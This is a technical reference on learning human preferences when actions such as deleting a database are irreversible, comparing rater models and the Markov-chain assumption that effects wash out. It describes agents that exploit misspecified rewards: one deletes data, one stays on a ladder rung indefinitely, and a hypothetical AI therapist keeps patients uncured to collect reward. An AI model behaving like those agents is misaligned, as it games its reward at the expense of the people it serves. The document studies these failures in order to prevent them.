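# Learning human preferences about irreversible actions when feedback models assume that effects wash out

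## Preference learning, lasting effects and long-run behaviour

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's judgements. A person compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to infer a goal that would explain them, and the system then trains towards that goal. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard stage in building the large language models behind chatbots. RLHF exists because many goals are hard to write as a formula. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, this request has no single right answer, so somebody has to judge which poem is better.

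People judge short pieces of behaviour, since nobody has time to watch a system run for years. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file or leaking a password, have effects that continue beyond anything a person sees. Much of the theory for inferring long-term goals from short judgements assumes that effects fade, so that how things began makes no difference in the long run.

### States, rewards and value

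Reinforcement learning describes the world as a set of states, each of which includes everything about the present that affects what happens next. At each step, the agent (the system that acts) takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is in itself. This framework is called a Markov decision process.

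The running example, which is original to this reference, is an agent that looks after a database. The database is either intact (W) or lost without backup (L).

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (intact) | keep | 1 | W |
| W (intact) | delete | 1 + b | L |
| L (lost) | anything | 0 | L |

The bonus b stands for whatever makes deletion tempting, perhaps freed storage or a task finished sooner. Here b = 5, so "delete" earns 6 while "keep" earns 1. "Delete" is irreversible because there is no available way to return to W afterwards.

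Reward has to be kept apart from value, which is the total future reward expected from a state onward. "Delete" has the higher reward but leads to a state whose value is zero. An agent that keeps the database for n steps earns n, and one that deletes it at once earns 6 however long the run. The two are level at six steps. From the seventh step on, keeping is ahead, and the lead grows without limit. (Lambert warns that writing on RLHF also uses "value" for a moral principle, often without marking the difference. Here it always means expected future reward.)

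An endless run can have an infinite total reward, which makes comparisons awkward. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The standard objective, as given in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021), is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Keeping the database for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, compared with 6 for deleting it.

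The other common remedy is to use the average reward per step. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024) defines this as the expected total reward over T steps divided by T, as T grows without limit. Keeping averages 1 and deleting averages 0. The bonus has no effect because it arrives only once, so its share of the average shrinks to zero as T grows.

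### From comparisons to a reward function

In practice, nobody has a table of rewards like the one above, so training has to infer the rewards from people's choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used Atari games and simulated robots to develop the procedure that most later work follows.

Their raters, the people who compare or score behaviour for training, watched pairs of segments. A segment is a finite sequence of states and actions, shown here as a video clip one to two seconds long. Raters could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and each experiment with real people required between half an hour and five hours of human time.

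A formula then links these choices to rewards. Start with a guess at the reward function and add up the guessed rewards inside each segment, giving totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the rater picks the first segment is

1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

This is the logistic, or Bradley–Terry, model, which dates from 1952. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a five-point lead gives 99.3%. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. An algorithm adjusts the guessed rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

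Meanwhile the agent trains to maximise the predicted reward, and clips of its new behaviour go back to the raters. The researchers used about an hour of feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they had no ready-made reward function. The raters saw less than 1% of what the agent did.

Researchers have proposed three scores for what raters respond to, and the sum of the rewards inside a segment is only one of them. The choice among the three matters a good deal when effects last. All three go into the same logistic formula, which uses only the difference between two scores. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons therefore identify rewards only relative to one another. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the database example, so that "keep" earns 0, "delete" earns 5 and every step in L earns −1, does not change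 the predicted choices between segments of equal length.

The core procedure is the same for language models. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the one they prefer. Liu and colleagues reproduce an example in which the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model's response is Jacob Zuma, the other's is Cyril Ramaphosa with advice to check a recent source, and the rater prefers the second. Developers first fine-tune a model on written examples of good answers. They then train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. This is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

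Many of these methods also treat prompts as independent, so they score each response without modelling a next state that it could affect. This simplification is reasonable for a question about a president, but it fits badly when the model can run commands on a live database, because the response to one prompt determines what data is left for the next.

### Recurrent classes and stationary distributions

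Whether an effect lasts depends on how the world behaves in the long run, and the mathematics for studying this is older than machine learning. Under a fixed policy, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Finite-State Markov Chains* defines the basic terms. A state is recurrent if the chain can return to it from every state reachable from it. Otherwise the state is transient, and the chain eventually leaves it for good. Recurrent states are grouped into classes, and once the chain enters a recurrent class, it never leaves and keeps revisiting every state in that class. Every finite-state chain has at least one recurrent class.

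A two-state example shows why the number of classes matters. Suppose that someone does keep backups. At each step, an intact database (W) fails with probability p = 0.01, and an engineer restores a lost one (L) with probability q = 0.2. In the long run, failures and restorations must balance, so the share of time in W times p equals the share of time in L times q. The share for W is therefore q/(p + q), or about 95%, and the share for L is about 5%. These shares form a stationary distribution, meaning that once the chain reaches them, they stay the same.

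The starting state does not affect the long-run share of time spent in each state. If one chain begins in W and another in L, the gap between their chances of being in W is multiplied by 1 − p − q = 0.79 at every step, and less than 1% of it remains after twenty steps. A single deletion in this world would therefore wash out, meaning that it would not change the long-run shares.

If p and q are both zero, the chain, in the MIT chapter's words, "stays forever where it starts", so W and L are each a recurrent class. Putting all the probability on W gives one stationary distribution, putting it all on L gives another, and any mixture of the two is also stationary. The chapter proves that, in general, the stationary distribution is unique exactly when the chain has a single recurrent class. Such a chain is called a unichain, whether or not it also has transient states, and a chain with several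 recurrent classes is called multichain.

The original database, without backups, produces both kinds of chain. Under the policy "always keep", it is the frozen chain just described, with two recurrent classes. Under "always delete", L is the only recurrent class and W is transient. A decision process is unichain only if every deterministic policy produces a unichain. The database is therefore not unichain, because "always keep", the policy one would want the agent to follow, produces two recurrent classes.

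The term "multichain" is used slightly differently for chains and decision processes. The 2026 paper *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* calls a chain multichain only when it is not a unichain, but treats multichain decision processes as the widest category, which includes unichain ones. A multichain decision process can therefore have several possible long-run outcomes, and the starting state or one early action may decide between them.

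### Three meanings of "ergodic"

Papers often assume that effects fade by calling the world "ergodic". The word has at least three meanings, and a world can satisfy one but not another.

In work on safe exploration, an environment is usually called ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe such an environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They point out that most physical systems are not ergodic. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot put itself back in the air. Sharma and colleagues define reversibility the same way, and their example of an irreversible outcome is a robot arm pushing an object out of its own reach. The database is not ergodic in this sense either, since no policy leads from L to W.

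Elsewhere, "ergodic" describes whether the long-run distribution is the same from every starting state. Sayedana and colleagues call a decision process ergodic when every deterministic policy gives one recurrent class containing all the states. Some authors also require that the chain not cycle with a fixed period. A weaker condition is enough for an effect to wash out, namely that the chain has one recurrent class, even if it also has transient states.

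Being able to return to an earlier state does not guarantee a single long-run distribution, or vice versa. If the agent has a "restore" action that turns L back into W, every state is reachable from every other. But an agent that keeps an intact database and never restores a lost one still has two possible long-run distributions, depending on where it starts. If instead there is no "restore" action and the disk is certain to fail one day whatever the agent does, every policy has the same single recurrent class, L. A deletion then washes out in the technical sense, but only because the database would have been lost anyway.

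Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use the remaining meaning. They call a reward process ergodic when the average reward over many runs at one moment equals the average over time along a single run. If a thousand copies of the database all follow "always keep", with half starting in W and half in L, the average reward across the copies is 0.5 at every step. The process is not ergodic, because each copy gets either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, so its average over time is never 0.5.

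Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected score per trip, about 89 points against 80, but the robot has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred trips on it. If the robot always takes the direct route, its expected lifetime total is about 8,900 points, which the safe route passes after 112 trips.

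The average outcome can also differ from the typical one when no single step is fatal. In a betting game used by Baumann and colleagues, a player stakes everything on a fair coin each round and either gains 50% or loses 40%. A player who starts with 100 has 225, 90, 90 or 36 after two rounds, depending on the tosses. The mean has risen to 110.25, but three of the four equally likely outcomes are losses, and after many rounds almost every player has close to nothing.

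They prove that the two averages agree in the long run for a unichain without a fixed cycle, but this agreement does not protect against permanent loss. A robot that always takes the direct route produces such a chain, with destruction as its only recurrent class, so both of its long-run averages are zero.

### The question about "delete"

The sense that matters most for learning from comparisons is the one about a single long-run distribution. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) prove that people's preferences between segments carry over to preferences about the endless future if the future a rater imagines spends the same long-run share of time in each state wherever it starts. They interpret this condition as a belief that each segment has only a "transient impact" on what follows.

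A rater who knows the database well may not believe that effects wash out. If asked to imagine a careful agent in charge, this rater expects an intact database to stay intact and a lost one to stay lost. The rater therefore has a good reason to prefer a segment that ends with the database intact (W) to one that ends with it lost (L), and that reason is almost entirely about what happens after the clip ends. What can a system learn from people about "delete" if its feedback model assumes that effects wash out?

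## Choosing a model of how people compare behaviour

What a system learns about "delete" depends on what its raters consider when they compare two segments, and on what the training algorithm assumes they consider. Some raters may judge only what happens on screen, others whether each action was the best available, and others how good the situation is when the segment ends. Each of these habits corresponds to one of the three scores researchers have used in the logistic formula.

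A segment of T steps ends in state s_T. V*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that acts optimally from then on, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The advantage of an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

| Score | Formula | What the rater has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | sum of r(s, a) over the T steps | Nothing beyond the segment |
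| Cumulative advantage | sum of Q*(s, a) − V*(s) over the T steps | How the world responds to each action, and what the best policy would earn |
| Bootstrapped return | sum of r(s, a) over the T steps, plus V(s_T) | How good the future looks from the last state, rightly or wrongly |

Christiano and colleagues used the partial return as the score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, instead proposed cumulative advantage and work with its negative, which they call regret. Marklund and Van Roy argue for the bootstrapped return, in which V is the rater's belief about the future.

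The partial return predicts odd preferences when a segment ends just before something important. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall and the segment ends before the crash, while in another segment a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second car loses reward during its segment, so a rater who followed the partial return would prefer the first segment.

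### Three scores for one deletion

If the discount factor in the database example is 0.99 instead of 0.9, an intact database with a careful agent is worth 100 instead of 10, and a lost one is still worth 0. Suppose two raters have the same goals but different beliefs. One knows that there is no backup. The other wrongly believes that a backup restores the data before the next step, so that the agent could delete the database and collect 6 at every step. The second rater therefore values both the intact and the lost database at 6/(1 − 0.99) = 600.

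| Score | Informed rater: keep | Informed rater: delete | Mistaken rater: keep | Mistaken rater: delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −94 | −5 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 100 | 6 | 595 | 600 |

(With discounting, the value of the last state shrinks by a factor of 0.99 for each step in the segment, so the informed rater's score for "keep" is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.)

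Under the partial return, both raters prefer "delete" with a probability of about 0.993, because their beliefs don't affect the choice. This isn't a problem if raters do choose that way, because an algorithm that assumes so will infer rewards of 1 and 6, and an agent that plans ahead with those rewards will keep the database. But an informed rater who thinks about the future will almost certainly choose "keep", and the algorithm will then infer rewards as if they alone determined that choice.

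The other two scores, bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage, predict the same choices here. When outcomes are deterministic and both segments start in the same state, the bootstrapped return equals the cumulative advantage plus the value of that starting state, which cancels out of the comparison. They differ in how an algorithm can interpret the mistaken rater.

Suppose first that the algorithm assumes people compare behaviour by cumulative advantage, and that its model of the environment correctly includes no backup. The rewards it learns must make deleting the database the best action and keeping it worse by 5, even though deletion is permanent. If "delete" earns 6 and a lost database earns 0, "keep" has to earn −4.94. The rater's false belief about backups therefore produces a penalty for keeping the database, and an agent trained on these rewards will delete it.

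An algorithm that assumes the bootstrapped return has somewhere else to put the belief. It fits two functions at once, the reward function and the rater's value function, and some comparisons separate them. If two segments have the same length and end in the same state, the rater attaches the same value to both endings, so only the rewards can explain the choice. Two such comparisons are enough for the database:

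- Deleting from W and waiting one step in L both end in L, and their scores differ by 6.
- "Keep, then delete" and "delete, then wait" also both end in L. Their discounted rewards are 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94 and 6.

If a step with the data lost has a reward of zero, the first comparison gives "delete" a reward of 6, and the second then gives "keep" a reward of 1. Both raters' answers produce these gaps, whatever they believe about backups. Comparing "keep" with "delete" then shows what each rater believes. The informed rater must value W 100 higher than L, while the mistaken rater must value them equally. The algorithm can ignore these values and let the agent plan with the right rewards and the true facts about backups.

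Marklund and Van Roy tested this separation with two simulated raters on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from each rater's choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had made the problem harder by removing every pair of segments that ended in the same state.

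Learning slowed considerably when one rater's values were multiplied by 2, 4 or 8. Using only pairs that ended in the same state sped it up again, most of all where the values were largest. The slowdown matters for irreversible actions because a permanent loss creates a very large difference in value. An informed rater who sees a gap of 94 points gives the same answer every time, which shows that the gap is large but gives hardly any information about the rewards that produce it.

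### When the algorithm assumes the wrong score

A designer rarely knows which score a rater uses. Marklund and Van Roy pair each score a rater might use with each score an algorithm might assume, and work out whether unlimited data would lead to a reward function that matches the rater's preferences.

| Rater chooses by | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes cumulative advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
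|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The partial return is a special case of the bootstrapped return, with every value set to zero, so an algorithm that assumes the bootstrapped return also works with raters who ignore the future, but one that assumes cumulative advantage does not. Marklund and Van Roy's counterexample has a good state and a bad state. In the good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and moving gives zero, but moving leads to the bad state, where every action gives a reward of −1. A rater who looks only at immediate rewards slightly prefers moving. The algorithm concludes that moving is the best action, and the agent leaves the good state. The database example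 has the same problem, because a rater who compares only 1 with 6 prefers "delete".

For raters who choose by cumulative advantage, Marklund and Van Roy assume that the algorithm knows how the world really works. If these raters are right about the world, all three algorithms succeed, because using advantages as rewards leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If they are wrong, all three fail, including the one that assumes the bootstrapped return, because these raters judge actions against what they believe to be best, so their choices never show how good an outcome is in itself. For example, a mistaken rater of this kind prefers "delete, then wait" to "keep, then delete" because they see no error in it. A mistaken rater who uses the bootstrapped return leans towards "keep, then delete", which has one more step with the database intact.

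The failures in the bottom row occur when raters look ahead but the algorithm assumes that they do not. Suppose that one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5 in the same state, but the rater sees the first followed by a state worth 1 and the second followed by a state worth −1. The first segment scores 1 and the second −0.5. If this pair appears often enough, an algorithm that assumes the partial return will assign the first action the higher reward. This error can occur even if the rater's values are accurate, and what the algorithm learns depends on which pairs the designer happened to show. Assuming cumulative advantage fails here too, since a rater who expects nothing from the future chooses by the partial return.

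On this evidence, the bootstrapped return is the safest assumption when raters may misjudge what is permanent. However, it requires the algorithm to estimate more from the same data, and its guarantee depends on several axioms, including that effects wash out.

### When value passes for reward

The most common arrangement in practice is probably that raters think ahead while the algorithm assumes they compare partial returns. This mismatch happens to be harmless in the database example. When the algorithm fits partial returns to the informed rater's one-step choices, it gives "keep" a reward of 100 instead of 1, but the agent still keeps the database. With the mistaken rater, who values both states equally, the algorithm recovers the true rewards.

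*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that the results can be much worse in other settings. The paper separates terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and care about health. An assistant that cannot tell the difference will cook more vegetables even for the person who dislikes them, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

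Their definition of this confusion covers any proxy reward function r̂ (the one the agent trains on) that mixes the true reward r with the value V*. The proxy conflates the two if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k are there because rescaling or shifting all rewards does not change which policy has the best average. The number β is the degree of conflation, and at β = 1 the agent is maximising value as though it were reward. V* here counts how far future rewards exceed the best long-run average, which keeps it finite without discounting.

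A three-state world is enough to show the damage. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, where it earns −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, where it earns a large reward M and returns to the common state.

When M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the right policy is always to move. The agent then spends about 98% of its time in the common state and about 1% in each of the others, for an average reward of 0.19. Suppose the proxy reward at the intermediate state is 1 instead of −1, as a small credit for being on the way to the goal, and everything else stays the same.

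| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Go to the intermediate state and stay there | 1 | −1 |

Training on the proxy therefore produces an agent that stops one step short of the goal and earns the worst possible average in this world. The proxy's degree of conflation is only about 0.10, and with these numbers anything above about 0.06 has the same result. Because of the long wait in the common state, the agent can reach the goal only about once in a hundred steps, so even a reward of 20 adds less to the average than a small credit that the agent can collect at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to this worst case once M is large enough and ε small enough.

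They also prove that ordinary reward learning can produce the confusion in its most extreme form. Suppose raters choose by the bootstrapped return, each comparison shows two single transitions from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states. Rewards attach to states in this proof, so the partial return that the algorithm fits to a transition is the reward of the first state plus the reward of the second. The rater's score is the reward of the first state plus the value of the second. Both segments start in the same state, so its reward cancels. To match the choices, the algorithm has to make the difference between any two states' learned rewards equal the difference between their values. With unlimited data, the learned reward function is therefore the value function, up to a constant.

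In the three-state world, the learned rewards are then 0 for the common state, 18.6 for the intermediate state and 19.8 for the goal. With these rewards, staying put earns 18.6 per step and always moving earns 0.38. Longer segments give a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, but the first theorem shows that a mixture can be bad enough.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a world prone to this failure. Some states have a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and some states have a high value and are easy to revisit but give much less reward than average. An outcome that can happen only once is the extreme case of the first property, so this failure can affect irreversible successes as well as irreversible losses. For example, an agent that should verify a backup and then carry out a one-way migration might instead keep verifying backups forever.

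Something similar happened in experiments on Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and completing the level ended the game, so it could earn nothing more. The learned reward function gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. As in the three-state example, the agent could reach the goal only once but could remain in an intermediate state for any length of time.

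The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues also expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. Their other realistic examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder earns proxy reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the therapist keeps asking for one-minute efforts and never works up to a cure.

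### The case for cumulative advantage

Wrongly assuming that raters compare partial returns does much less harm if they choose by cumulative advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that the algorithm then learns the advantages and uses them as rewards. In the database example with an informed rater, the learned rewards are 0 for "keep", −94 for "delete" and 0 for waiting in L. The best action in every state earns exactly zero, so the agent gains nothing by lingering anywhere, and the optimal policies are the same as under the true rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why the standard method works as well as it does.

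That protection depends on the zeros being accurate. Suppose the algorithm estimates the advantage of "keep" as −1 instead of 0 and gets everything else right. Keeping the database forever now adds up to −100, while deleting it gives −94 once and nothing afterwards. An agent that plans ahead with these numbers deletes the database because of an error of about 1% of the range. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state still keeps it, because −1 is higher than −94.

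Knox and colleagues found this pattern in small grid worlds. An agent that plans ahead is biased towards ending the task when the estimated advantages add up to a negative total around every possible loop, and towards never ending it when some loop has a positive total. Planning ahead and acting directly on the estimates performed differently in 75 of 1,080 training runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of a task to the training data brought the estimates closer to zero but did not remove the bias. Knox and colleagues recommend acting directly on the estimated advantages, which is also simpler.

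In their earlier paper, Knox and colleagues argue for modelling raters as comparing segments by regret. Only optimal segments have zero regret, so a complete set of such comparisons shows which actions are optimal in every state. They prove that an algorithm that assumes this model and has unlimited data generated by it will find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They also give three situations in which choices based on partial return do not contain enough information to do this, even when the algorithm correctly assumes that raters choose by partial return.

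Comparisons can leave the best behaviour undetermined when outcomes depend on chance. For example, an agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble, with equal chances of losing 10 and of winning a prize. A rater who always prefers the better outcome ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. The same problem arises in tasks that can end early, because comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined. If that constant changes the reward per step from −1 to 1, the best behaviour changes from reaching the exit quickly to never leaving.

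The third problem is that one-step comparisons by the partial return contain no information about the discount factor, which can determine whether a permanent action is worth taking. With rewards of 1 and 6, keeping the database is best only if the discount factor is above 5/6. A rater who follows the partial return gives the same answer whatever the discount factor, while one who follows cumulative advantage switches from "delete" to "keep" as it rises past 5/6, so their choices reveal whether it is high enough to justify keeping the data.

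Knox and colleagues compared the regret and partial return models on 100 random grid worlds, training each on choices simulated with that same model. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every amount of data. It also predicted their human raters' choices somewhat better, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better).

These advantages depend on demanding assumptions. Raters have to recognise good decisions, and to prefer a good decision with a bad outcome to a bad decision with a lucky one. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is less plausible when raters have less expertise. The score also penalises only the action that did the damage. Once the data are gone, waiting in L is the best available action, so a segment recorded after the deletion scores zero, the same as a segment of flawless care for an intact database. A rater who uses the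 bootstrapped return would prefer the segment with the intact database by 100 points.

A 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues reinterprets existing practice for language models. Developers usually treat each prompt as independent, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the later consequences, so choosing the highest score is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations. But if the score is an advantage, the score for a command that wipes a disk is only as good as the rater's understanding of what the command does.

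### Raters who forecast the agent they are watching

Judging an action against the best possible policy is hard for a rater who may not know what that policy is. Two proposals from 2026 instead have raters predict what the agent they are evaluating will do next.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that the score of an n-step segment is the discounted reward of its first n − 1 steps plus γ^(n−1) times a forecast. The forecast estimates, to within ν, the current policy's future reward from the last state and action onwards. A rater watching a robot walk towards a target only has to imagine it carrying on in the same way. The SP3O algorithm trains no reward model. It collects several judgements of each pair, inverts the logistic formula to turn the share of votes into a difference in score, and updates the policy directly from those differences.

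In the database example, this kind of foresight makes the weight of a permanent loss depend on the agent's policy. If the current policy always deletes, an intact database will survive only until the next step, so "keep" scores 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94 and "delete" scores 6. The rater then prefers "keep" with a probability of 72%. With a careful agent, the gap would be 94 points and the rater would almost certainly prefer "keep". The rater is still more likely to choose the right action in both cases, but early in training, when the agent is least careful, the feedback greatly understates the loss from deleting.

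The length of the segments matters too. If raters see N steps in total, Assmus and colleagues bound the error in estimating how good a policy is, with probability 1 − δ, by

(1/(1 − γ))·√(n·log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(n−1)·ν.

The first term grows with the segment length n, because longer segments mean fewer of them, and the second shrinks, because the forecast counts for less. In a simulated running task, the best length increased as raters saw more steps. For permanent effects, though, the second term shrinks slowly. At a discount factor of 0.99, the forecast still has 61% of its weight in a 50-step segment, so if a rater's forecast after the loss of a database is 100 points too high, the resulting error is still 61 points.

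SP3O did best in all three robot simulations at the longest time horizon, with at least one choice of segment length. The raters were simulated, and their forecasts came from what the agent actually went on to do, so these results do not show how well the method works when raters forecast wrongly. When the researchers trained a language model to produce less toxic text, SP3O beat one rival method and performed about as well as another, but the simulated rater compared only the toxicity of the sentences and made no forecasts.

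Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply a related idea to chains of written reasoning. They argue that people judge an unfinished argument by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Their regret for a step is V* minus the future reward that the model that wrote it will earn. This regret also counts the writer's later mistakes, whereas Knox and colleagues' version assumes perfect behaviour after the step. When the same agent could take either of two actions in the same state, V* cancels and the comparison depends only on the predicted future reward, so a rater watching the always-deleting agent would again prefer "keep" with 72% probability.

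Kim and colleagues show that this regret splits into two parts. One is the quantity used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other measures how far the writer's later steps depart from the best ones. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their method won 36.6% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, while DPO won 23.9%. KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad labels, won 34.7% there and beat their method on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, by 30.4% to 27.1%. In the mathematics experiments, the preferences came from checking whether the final answer was correct. All of these tasks end when the model has given its answer, so the results provide little evidence about feedback on actions whose effects continue afterwards.

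## Checking whether the model can express a permanent loss

The guarantee for the bootstrapped return depends on a theorem, and one condition of that theorem excludes raters who believe that data loss is permanent. Many raters of a system that can delete things will believe this. In the database example, no combination of rewards and values can then reproduce their preferences.

### The axioms and the Alignment Theorem

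Marklund and Van Roy distinguish preferences between segments, written ⪰∂, from preferences between lotteries, written ⪰. A lottery here is a probability distribution over endless sequences of states and actions. People can report only their preferences between segments, while an agent that will run indefinitely needs their preferences between lotteries. Two axioms connect the two kinds of preference.

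- Under Axiom 1, some reward function r expresses ⪰. If v_γ(ℓ) is the expected discounted reward of lottery ℓ, then ℓ ⪰ ℓ′ exactly when the limit of v_γ(ℓ) − v_γ(ℓ′), as γ rises to 1, is at least zero.
- Under Axiom 2, the rater imagines some future, made up of a policy π and transition probabilities P, and ranks segments by it. So h ⪰∂ h′ exactly when ℙ(·|h) ⪰ ℙ(·|h′), where ℙ(·|h) is the lottery that begins with segment h and continues under π and P. The pair (π, P) must give the same long-run share of time in each state from every starting state.

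If both axioms hold, the Alignment Theorem guarantees a pair (r, V) whose bootstrapped returns rank all segments as the rater does:

h ⪰∂ h′ exactly when Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) ≥ Σ r(s′_t, a′_t) + V(s′_T′).

The theorem also guarantees that r expresses ⪰ in every such pair. A designer who finds rewards and values that fit all the comparisons can therefore discard the values and train on the rewards.

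Preferences about permanent loss are compatible with Axiom 1. Keeping the database forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) and deleting it is worth 6, so the difference grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In general, the lottery with the higher long-run average is preferred, and one-off gains matter only when the averages are equal. The axiom does exclude some preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a 2022 paper, recounts a result by Abel and colleagues that no reward function over the given states can express certain preferences, such as those where how good an action is depends on what the agent does elsewhere. A rater who tolerates deletion only by agents that would make backups in other situations might have such a preference.

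### Where the single long-run average enters

An endless future usually has an infinite total reward, so the proof subtracts the average reward r̄ from every step. What remains after the segment adds up to a finite number, Ṽ(s_T), which depends only on the segment's last state. The segment's score becomes

Σ (r(s_t, a_t) − r̄) + Ṽ(s_T),

which is a bootstrapped return. This works because r̄ is the same number after every segment. One long-run distribution means one long-run average, so the offset is constant, and r − r̄ ranks lotteries exactly as r does. This is where the proof needs the rater to believe that each segment has only a "transient impact".

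The rest of the proof shows that the comparisons determine the rewards up to scale and a constant. Suppose two candidate reward functions both give the best action 1 and the worst action 0, but the first gives a third action 0.6 and the second gives it 0.4. The first ranks a long run of the third action above an equally long random mixture, half best and half worst, that ends in the same state. The second ranks the mixture higher, so the two functions cannot both fit the rater's answers.

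In this argument, any sequence of states and actions counts as a segment, even an impossible one. To weigh deletions against ordinary upkeep this way, a rater would have to judge a clip in which the agent deletes the same intact database fifty times, which no recording can show. For irreversible actions, the size of the reward therefore has to come from how often raters choose each option under the logistic formula.

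### A preference that no rewards and values fit

This derivation is original to this reference. Suppose the rater knows there is no backup and imagines an agent that always keeps an intact database. This future has two recurrent classes, with average rewards of 1 and 0, so it violates the requirement in Axiom 2. A pair (r, V) could still happen to fit, but four segments rule this out.

| Segment | Rewards, including the imagined future | Total |
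|---|---|---|
| (W) | 1, 1, 1, … | infinite |
| (W, keep, W) | 1, 1, 1, … | infinite |
| (W, delete, L) | 6, 0, 0, … | 6 |
| (W, keep, W, delete, L) | 1, 6, 0, … | 7 |

The definition allows a segment with no steps, such as (W). The rater is indifferent between (W) and (W, keep, W) because they have the same future. Their scores must therefore be equal, so V(W) = r(keep) + V(W), which gives r(keep) = 0.

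The rater also prefers (W, keep, W, delete, L) to (W, delete, L), because the first earns 1 more. This requires r(keep) + r(delete) + V(L) > r(delete) + V(L), so r(keep) > 0. No pair can satisfy both conditions. An extra kept step adds nothing when keeping continues forever but adds something when deletion is about to follow, and the model uses the same r(keep) in both cases.

A designer could easily miss the problem. Suppose the data include every comparison above except the one between the two segments that end in L. A model with rewards of 0 for "keep", 6 for "delete" and 0 for waiting in L, and with V(W) = 100 and V(L) = 0, then fits the data perfectly and correctly predicts that the rater prefers an intact database. But once the designer discards V, an agent trained on these rewards gets 0 for keeping the database forever and 6 for deleting it, so it deletes the database.

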